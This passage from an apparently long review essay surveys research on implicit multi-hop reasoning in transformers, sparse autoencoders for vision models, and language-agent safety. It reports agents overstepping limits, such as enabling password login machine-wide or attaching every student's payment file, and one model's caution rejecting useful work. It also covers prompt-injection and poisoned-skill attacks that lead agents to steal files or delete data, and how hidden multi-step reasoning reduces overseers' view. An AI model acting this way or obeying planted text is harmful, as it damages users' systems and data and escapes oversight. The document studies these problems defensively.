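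The count also explains why the size of the data made no difference. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals, so their proportion stays the same, whereas raising the ratio increases only the total for memorizing. By the same reasoning, at a ratio of about 1 the circuit would need to store about as much as memorizing does. The ratio in real text may well be closer to 1 for obscure facts, which people seldom mention together.

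### Where the rule stops working

The model fails out of distribution because the circuit needs a second copy of a fact, in the upper layers, to use it as a second hop. A fact that never served as a second hop in training exists only in the lower layers, which the network has already passed by the time it needs the fact. Wang and colleagues found that the bridge still appeared at layer 5 in these cases, so the first hop was working.

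In the 2024 test, each of the two facts in a question had appeared in training only on its own. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated the hops more cleanly by also testing questions in which this was true of just one fact. The model eventually succeeded when that fact was the first hop but failed when it was the second. The paper also explains why training on a single fact doesn't put a copy in the upper layers. The lower layers have already found the answer by the time the upper layers take over, so the upper layers only have to pass it on. When the researchers trained the upper layers separately on the missing single facts, in the form of internal states instead of words, accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially, which is good evidence for this explanation.

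This would also explain why writing out the steps helps. Once a model has written "Michelle", the name becomes part of the input, and the lower layers can look up her birth year.

Another remedy is to pass information through the same weights again. Wang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, and the model learned to succeed on out-of-distribution cases, though more slowly than on in-distribution ones. Zhang and colleagues got similar results from this looped design. A small model in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, reached 97 percent accuracy when only the second hop was new and 84 percent when both were. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, the figures were 79 and 66 percent.

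Changing the training data can also narrow the gap. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the ordinary architecture but showed the model each individual fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front, which put the fact in the position of a second hop. In a small world of 200 entities, this closed the gap entirely. It worked only if the facts already used in combinations also appeared in the new format, presumably because they link the format to the rule. In the original world of 2,000 entities, accuracy rose but had not reached its maximum when training ended. At least in small worlds, the gap therefore comes partly from how the facts are presented in training, not only from the architecture.

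However, a model can answer a two-hop question correctly without taking two steps. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) added training examples that map each bridge to itself ("Michelle" to "Michelle") and left out combined facts. Their models still answered two-hop questions, but so did a one-layer model that only adds up the contributions of the words in the question. That model can't look up one fact and then another, and had instead learned a direct association between the subject and the answer. Accuracy was nearly perfect with one first-hop relation and fell steadily as the number rose to nine. Venuto and Venuto tried a version of this remedy in their own world, which had 20 relations, and it failed completely.

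### Is grokking worth the wait?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, suggest that grokking is less important than the 2024 results made it seem. Working with models that share weights across layers, they gave one model examples of the held-back facts in both positions. It was answering by way of the bridge within 300,000 steps, whereas a model without those examples took about a million steps to grok and answer the same way. In their view, the path forms early, and grokking is the slow process of connecting more facts to it. They also produced a model that showed the same late rise in accuracy but whose answers did not pass through the bridge, so a learning curve alone is poor evidence of how a model reasons.

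Their last experiment, which taught the finished models 2,000 new facts, bears on Su's hope for agents that keep learning after deployment. A model with a working circuit could use a new fact as the first hop almost at once, but not as the second hop, even though it found the right bridge. To use the fact as the second hop, it needed either another long round of training or many more combined examples. This is a stricter test than the one Zhang and colleagues' looped models passed, because those models had the held-back facts from the start of training. Sharing weights helps a model combine facts it learned together, but it may not let the model apply an old rule to new facts. He and colleagues tested only weight-sharing models, so their claim about identical paths may not carry over to the ordinary transformers of the 2024 study.

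### Comparison, and a contest with larger models

The out-of-distribution failure depends on the task. In a second task, Wang and colleagues had models compare two entities on an attribute, such as which of two people is older. There were 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and the models saw 10 percent of the values only as isolated facts. The models again generalized late, but this time they could also make comparisons using the isolated facts.

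The circuit explains this result. Looking up one person's age doesn't require the other's, so the lower layers retrieve both at once and the upper layers compare them. All the facts are stored in one place, and the network retrieves an isolated fact in the same way as any other. Two tasks that each require two facts and a rule can therefore give opposite results, depending on whether one lookup needs the result of the other.

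Wang and colleagues then made comparison much harder by withholding some people's ages and giving only scattered comparisons between those people and others whose ages were known. To work out that Ann is older than Dan, for instance, a model might have to find that Ann is older than Bob, that Bob is 40 and Cat is 35, and that Cat is older than Dan. Each attribute had about 28,000 facts, and nothing in the question pointed to Bob or Cat.

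| Model | Where it had the facts | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small grokked transformer | In its weights | 99.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, answering directly | In the prompt, after retrieval | 37.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering directly | In the prompt, after retrieval | 33.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, writing out its steps | In the prompt, after retrieval | 31.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, writing out its steps | In the prompt, after retrieval | 12.0 |

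Guessing would score 33.3 percent. Gemini scored so low when it wrote out its steps mainly because it often concluded that the answer could not be determined, which counted as wrong. The grokked model had worked out most of the missing ages during training, although the training did not require this.

Wang and colleagues take this as a demonstration of what parametric memory can do, and it does show that training can compress scattered facts into something far more useful than the original list. But the comparison was uneven, because the small model trained at length on exactly these facts and could do nothing else, while the large models were given thousands of shuffled sentences once, without tools. A short program could solve the task by using the comparisons to narrow down each missing age, and Su values language agents partly for their ability to write such programs. The large models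 are also old now (GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024), so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do with the same prompt.

HippoRAG, Su's graph-based document store, is the group's non-parametric counterpart to this work. A language model builds the graph by extracting facts from each document as subject, relation and object. When a question arrives, the system starts from the names in it and spreads a score along the links, using a variant of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. It then ranks documents by the total score of the names they contain. The system combines information during the search rather than in the weights, so a new document is usable as soon as it is indexed, and a reader can check the source. Wang and colleagues call the two kinds of memory complementary because weights integrate information but lose detail, while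 a store keeps everything exactly. But a store only finds the facts. In the age task, the large models couldn't combine the retrieved facts, even though those facts were enough to settle every question.

### What larger models can do now

Large models have become much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as who won a Nobel Prize in the year given by 1900 plus an element's atomic number, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31 percent and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent. The newer two did best when the question was followed by filler (the numbers from 1 to 300), which apparently let them do more computation before answering.

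In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani asked models to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 30 percent of the time. Astra's accuracy fell to 70 percent when the question described Belgrade only as the last national capital down the Danube, and to 20 percent when it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops, against two or three for Sol. He used only 24 prompts, but he made up many of them himself, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation. This matters for safety because an overseer can read less of an agent's reasoning when the agent does more steps without writing them down.

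One possible cause is the remedy from the small experiments, passing text through the same layers more than once. According to Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, The Information reported that Astra does this, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Raschka thinks the report is probably right but credits most of Astra's general quality to better training methods and data.

Results still depend heavily on the type of fact. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models then combined the facts they knew in about 80 percent of cases when the bridge was a country, but in only 5 percent when it was a year. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught existing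 models invented facts and found that the models could combine an invented fact with a familiar one but not with another invented one. That fits the small experiments, in which models could use a fact as a second hop only after doing so in training.

Even large models can be slow to learn implicit reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) described models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), that had to follow one link and read off a birth year, with everything they needed in seven short sentences. The ordinary transformers among them scored about 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and lost most of that advantage when the prompt included some background text. By contrast, on a lookup task with up to ten hops, Astra made no mistakes and GPT-5.5 scored 63 percent, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*.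 In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on chains of two to four hops. They found that the training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and that the number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops.

It is less clear whether large models use anything like the 2024 circuit. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that in existing models the final answer can become readable in earlier layers than the bridge, which is hard to reconcile with a model working through the hops in order. Lin and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts. After further training on single facts, models gave more weight to the right city when a prompt asked where a novel was born and didn't mention an author. The small experiments show what a transformer can learn and one way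 it can fail, but commercial models may use a quite different mechanism.

### Finding features in vision models

An eight-layer network with an invented vocabulary is fairly easy to trace. In a larger model, a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers first need better units to study. Stevens, Chao, Berger-Wolf and Su (2025) worked on this problem for image models in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*.

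A sparse autoencoder is a network trained on the internal states of another network. It takes the state for one patch of an image, a list of several hundred numbers, and rewrites it as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. It then has to rebuild the original state from the few nonzero features. Training penalizes both rebuilding errors and active features, which pushes each feature to represent something that recurs. To interpret a feature, a person looks at the image patches that activate it most.

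That gives only a guess, so the researchers test it with a method similar to causal tracing. They turn the feature up or down, put the edited state back into the original model and let it finish running. In one example, a classifier recognized a blue jay. When they suppressed a feature that seemed to represent blue feathers, the classifier chose Clark's nutcracker, a mostly grey bird. Other edits changed how a model labeled parts of a scene, such as sand, while leaving most of the other labels unchanged. None of these edits required retraining the model.

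They also compared CLIP, which learned from images with captions, with DINOv2, which learned from images alone. CLIP had features for ideas that look different from picture to picture, including one for Brazil. They did not find similar features in DINOv2, which suggests that captions shape which concepts a vision model forms. They trained an autoencoder on BioCLIP, a model for recognizing species, as well.

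The edits show that a feature influences the output, which a gallery of matching images cannot show. They don't prove that the feature's label is right, since a feature labeled "blue feathers" might respond to a texture that blue jays have. An autoencoder also reconstructs each state imperfectly, and one of another size may divide the same information differently. The failure to find a Brazil feature in DINOv2 is weaker evidence than the blue jay result, because a larger autoencoder or a different set of images might reveal one.

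## Risk: what Su says and what the safety tests found

### Su's position

In his 2023 essay, Su called the risks of language agents "very serious". He expected agents to inherit the known problems of language models, such as bias and invented facts, and to make some of them worse. He thought agents could also take irreversible actions. He therefore separated read-only tools, such as a calculator, from tools that change something in the world, such as one that sends email. A wrong calculation may spoil the agent's later reasoning, but an agent that mishears a colleague's name, "Sara", as "Satya" can immediately send a meeting invitation to the chief executive.

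Su recommended that agents ask the user to confirm before taking any state-changing action, as the Outlook assistant his Microsoft team built did. He recognized that constant confirmation soon becomes a burden, and he knew of no good general solution. Even so, he was "conservatively optimistic" that people would tame these agents.

In a 2026 interview, Su said static rules are not enough and that safer agents will come from competence in a well-defined domain, which is also the argument for his company's product. Neither the essay nor the interview discusses catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of advanced AI. The essay addresses regulation only by listing regulators among the groups that should help reduce the risks.

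Su has also co-written several papers that test agents for safety, most of them with Huan Sun. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, funds him and two colleagues to build a virtual environment for testing and defending computer-use agents.

### Attacks through what an agent reads

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, to try to divert it from its user's task. In *A Trembling House of Cards?*, Mo, Liao and colleagues (2024) described 12 ways to attack a language agent, including prompt injection. They imagined an all-purpose assistant called ULTRON and asked what could go wrong with its perception, its reasoning and memory, and its actions. In one scenario, dishonest sellers flood a shopping site with fake reviews, and ULTRON recommends their goods. They took no measurements, but argued that the scenarios were plausible because similar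 attacks had worked on language models that were not agents. Later papers did measure attacks. *AdvAgent* (2024), for example, ran automated attacks on SeeAct, the web agent from Su's group, in 440 tasks.

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why planted text misleads agents. In its experiment, language models answered questions from memory and then saw evidence against their answers. They tended to keep their answers when the evidence came from crude word swaps, such as a sentence that made London the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. But they very readily accepted a false answer when ChatGPT wrote a coherent passage supporting it and they saw no other evidence. One such passage described the town of Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and several museums. Coherence seems to have largely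 determined whether the models accepted the evidence, and false text can be coherent too. When they saw evidence on both sides, they favored their original answers.

These were 2023 models, and believing a false statement is not the same as obeying a planted instruction. Still, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, found something similar with computer-use agents. Their attacks worked best in a chat program. They suggest this is because agents may trust a direct message more than a forum comment, and because a request to send a file looks normal in a chat.

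In their test, a user asks an agent to look something up online and then do something on the user's computer, such as installing software. The agent works on a virtual computer connected to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. The attacker can write only where any user could, for example in a comment. There are nine ordinary tasks and 24 harmful goals, which include stealing files, deleting data and shutting down services. Each task and each goal is worded in two ways, and pairing every version of the tasks with every version of the goals gives 864 tests.

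In the main test, the agent started on the page with the planted text. Attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in 66.2 percent of cases and against Claude 3.7 Sonnet's computer-use version in 42.9 percent. OpenAI's Operator had the lowest rate, at 7.6 percent. Each test ran three times and counted as a successful attack if any run succeeded, so these rates are higher than a single attempt would give. But they may understate the danger from more capable agents, since GPT-4o tried to carry out the attacker's goal in 92.5 percent of cases and often failed only because it lacked the skill.

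Operator's low rate depends on the user. Operator has an attack detector and asks for confirmation before critical actions, and the scoring assumed that the user would stop the attack whenever either safeguard raised an alarm at the right moment. With a user who approved everything, the rate rose to 30.9 percent. Su's worry about the burden of confirmation therefore also applies to security, because people who get too many requests tend to stop reading them.

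Liao and colleagues then picked 50 of the most successful attacks and had the agents start from the beginning of the task:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded (%) | What most often stopped the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, user heeds warnings | 10 | The attack detector (30 cases) |
| Operator, user approves everything | 42 | The agent ignored the planted text (16) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50 | The agent never reached the page (15) |
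| Claude Opus 4 | 48 | The agent never reached the page (11) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | The run ended abruptly (10) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83 | The agent noticed the attack (3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | The agent noticed the attack (25) |

Ordinary confirmation requests stopped only three attacks on Operator, so its defense came mostly from the detector, not from the kind of check that Su praised in Outlook. Among the Claude models, greater skill at first made attacks more likely to succeed, because earlier models had been too clumsy to complete some of them. Opus 4.6 noticed half of the attacks and carried out the other half. None failed because it got lost or made a mistake. Noticing half is real progress on defense, though attackers can try more than once. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which this test does not cover.

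Four added defenses did little to stop the same 50 attacks. The best version of either detection tool detected 30 percent of them. With a warning in the agent's standing instructions, the attacks still succeeded near 50 percent of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and against Operator with the approving user. A model specially trained to ignore planted instructions still followed about half of them.

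### Attacks through the skills an agent keeps

A skill is a reusable package of instructions, reference documents and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of job. People share skills publicly, and an agent is supposed to follow them, whereas it can treat a web page with suspicion. *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when someone publishes a harmful skill. Its 879 tests use 71 skills and cover 12 kinds of harm, including leaked data, falsified results and damaged system settings.

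In 687 of the tests, the harm happens during the task the agent loads the skill for. In the other 192, the first task looks harmless but alters the stored skill, and the harm comes when a later task reuses the skill. Attackers had the highest success rates against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4, at 86.3 percent for immediate harm and 69.3 percent for delayed harm. They had the lowest against Claude Opus 4.7, at 27.4 and 9.4 percent.

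Some of that resistance was luck, because Opus 4.7 often never used the harmful file. When it did, the attack succeeded about 41 percent of the time in both kinds of test. Opus 4.7 also completed fewer of users' tasks with harmful skills installed than with clean ones (47.6 percent compared with 61.4 percent), probably because its caution sometimes led it to reject the useful parts of a skill along with the harmful ones.

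Delayed attacks are harder for an agent to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused 25.3 percent of immediate attacks but only 2.1 percent of delayed ones, presumably because nothing in the first task looks harmful. Users may not notice an attack either, since when an immediate attack succeeded, the agent also completed the user's own task 48 percent of the time on average. The best scanner setup caught 55.6 percent of immediate attacks and 68.8 percent of delayed ones. Warnings in the agent's instructions were unreliable, and checking each step either missed attacks or blocked too much harmless work.

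Su hopes agents will learn continually, and he thinks a library of skills is one way they might store their experience. But an agent that keeps and rewrites skills can carry harm from one task into the next, which complicates that hope.

The best reply is that the harm came from an outsider who wrote these skills and planted the change, not from the agent's own lessons. An agent that learned only from its work inside one company wouldn't need public skills. Its operator could also lock the skills during ordinary tasks and review any proposed change before the next task, which should stop the delayed attacks in the form that Ning and colleagues tested. They also recommend tighter control over what an agent may access and change.

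I doubt any operator could apply this reply cheaply.

A learning agent has to write to its store at some point, and some of the material it learns from, such as incoming email, comes from outsiders. Someone would also have to read the proposed changes, which brings back the burden of confirmation. A reviewer can at least read written skills, but not lessons stored in the agent's weights.

### Harm without an attacker

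Agents can also take unsafe actions that depart from the user's intent when neither the request nor the environment is malicious. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this unintended behavior in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*. In their main example, a user wants a restricted account on a computer accessed through SSH, a standard system for secure remote login. The agent enables password login for the whole machine, which makes every account easier to attack. In another case, a user asks an agent to prepare a reminder for students who owe tuition and to include "any supporting finance documents for context". The agent attaches a file that shows every student's payment status.

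Such failures are rare, so the team built a system called AutoElicit to search for them. A language model takes an ordinary computer task, identifies a plausible harm, and rewords the request slightly to make that harm more likely. The agent then carries out the request. If nothing goes wrong, the model revises the wording based on what happened and the agent tries again, for up to ten rounds. Other models filter out wordings that are unrealistic or that instruct the agent to cause the harm. The search began with 361 variations of 66 tasks.

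With Claude Haiku 4.5, it found harm from up to 72.5 percent of the starting variations in operating-system tasks and up to 60.8 percent in tasks involving several applications. These figures do not measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because the team kept only tasks that had caused no harm in repeated runs with their original wording, then searched for a wording that did. Human reviewers also upheld only 79.5 percent of the harms they rechecked. If the same share held for the operating-system tasks, the 72.5 percent would fall to about 58. Still, the results show that changing a few innocent words in a request can lead the agent to cause harm.

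Earlier evidence of such behavior was largely anecdotal. Jones and colleagues note that it came from AI companies' evaluations of their own models and from online reports of agents that had damaged people's systems.

Jones and colleagues distinguish unintended behavior from mistakes. An agent that clicks "Delete" when it meant to click "Save" has made a mistake, which greater skill should fix. Deliberately changing the whole machine's login settings is unintended behavior, because the agent has misjudged what its user would accept. Jones and colleagues do not expect greater capability alone to fix that. Su is a co-author, yet in 2026 he said that safety would come from competence.

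The two views are compatible if competence means expertise rather than general capability. When the team grouped hundreds of successful cases, it found that agents often broke unstated rules: preserve data, change only what the task requires, and grant no more access than necessary. An experienced system administrator knows these rules, and Su counts this sort of judgment as expertise.

A little evidence supports this reply. The team took 117 wordings that had caused harm in Claude models and tried them on seven other agents. The two EvoCUA agents, which had learned from large amounts of simulated computer use, had the lowest rates of harm, at 35.0 and 37.6 percent of the wordings, compared with 41.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48.7 percent for Operator. But the gap between the best EvoCUA agent and Sonnet is only seven wordings, and other differences in training could explain it. A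 better test would run AutoElicit on one agent before and after it gained experience in a domain.

It can also be hard to tell misjudgment from error. Jones and colleagues do so partly by reading the agent's written reasoning, which they admit may not match its actual reasoning. Operator shows no written reasoning, and the latest models can do several steps of their reasoning implicitly.

The paper, which lists Su as an author, sets aside a more extreme category in which an agent schemes, deceives people or resists shutdown. An appendix calls this "a rare but catastrophic risk" and leaves it to future research.

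### Checks before an action

If confirming everything is a burden, an agent could ask only when an action matters. That requires a guardrail, a separate check that judges each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, had trained annotators label 4,939 actions on 193 websites by their consequences:

| Risk | Consequences | Examples |
|---|---|---|
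| Safe | Trivial, with no lasting effect | Opening a page; typing a review without posting it |
| Low | Minor and reversible, for the user alone | Adding an item to a cart; logging out |
| High | Serious or irreversible, perhaps for other people too | Posting the review; sending an email; deleting an account |

The user decides whether the agent should pause at low risk or only at high risk, and can then approve the action, reject it or change it. This directly addresses the problem Su raised in 2023, provided the risk labels are right. Leading models from early 2025 labeled fewer than 60 percent of actions correctly on average. Training on WebGuard raised a small open model's accuracy from 37 to 80 percent, and the share of high-risk actions it caught from 20 to 76 percent. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95 percent too low, because one risky action in 20 would still get through.

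The trained model caught 90.2 percent of high-risk actions on new sites in subject areas covered by its training, but only 66.8 percent on social and entertainment sites, which its training left out. That fits Su's view that safety depends on knowing a domain. The model also raised false alarms, such as treating a "Checkout" button as a purchase when the button only opened the next page. Zheng and colleagues suggest that guardrails need better predictions of what a click will do, which WebDreamer is meant to provide.

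Another way to decide when to ask is to estimate whether the agent has chosen the right action. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) does this for tool calls, the commands an agent uses to operate other software. Its method, MICE, uses the logit lens to read a version of the command from each layer of the model, then measures how closely each version resembles the final one. The idea is that a command that formed gradually deserves more trust than one that changed in the last few layers. A small classifier combines these measurements with the model's confidence to estimate the probability, *p*, that the command is correct.

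Whether to act then depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a correct call is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0 and a wrong call is worth −*c*. If the call is correct with probability *p*, acting is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is better than doing nothing only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If an error does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the agent should act only when it is more than 90 percent sure.

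At that level of risk, one small Llama model that relied on its own confidence scored −0.323 per request, worse than the zero it would have scored by never acting. With MICE it scored 0.024, barely above zero. When the penalty for an error only equaled the reward for a success, MICE raised the model's score from 0.015 to 0.100. MICE prevents a lot of harm, but in risky settings it does so mainly by keeping a weak model from acting. Larger models, which make fewer errors, might gain more, but the experiments covered only models with 3 or 8 billion parameters.

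MICE estimates whether a command matches the request, so it might stop the invitation meant for Sara from going to the wrong recipient. It would probably help less in the SSH case, where the agent could have high confidence in a harmful plan.
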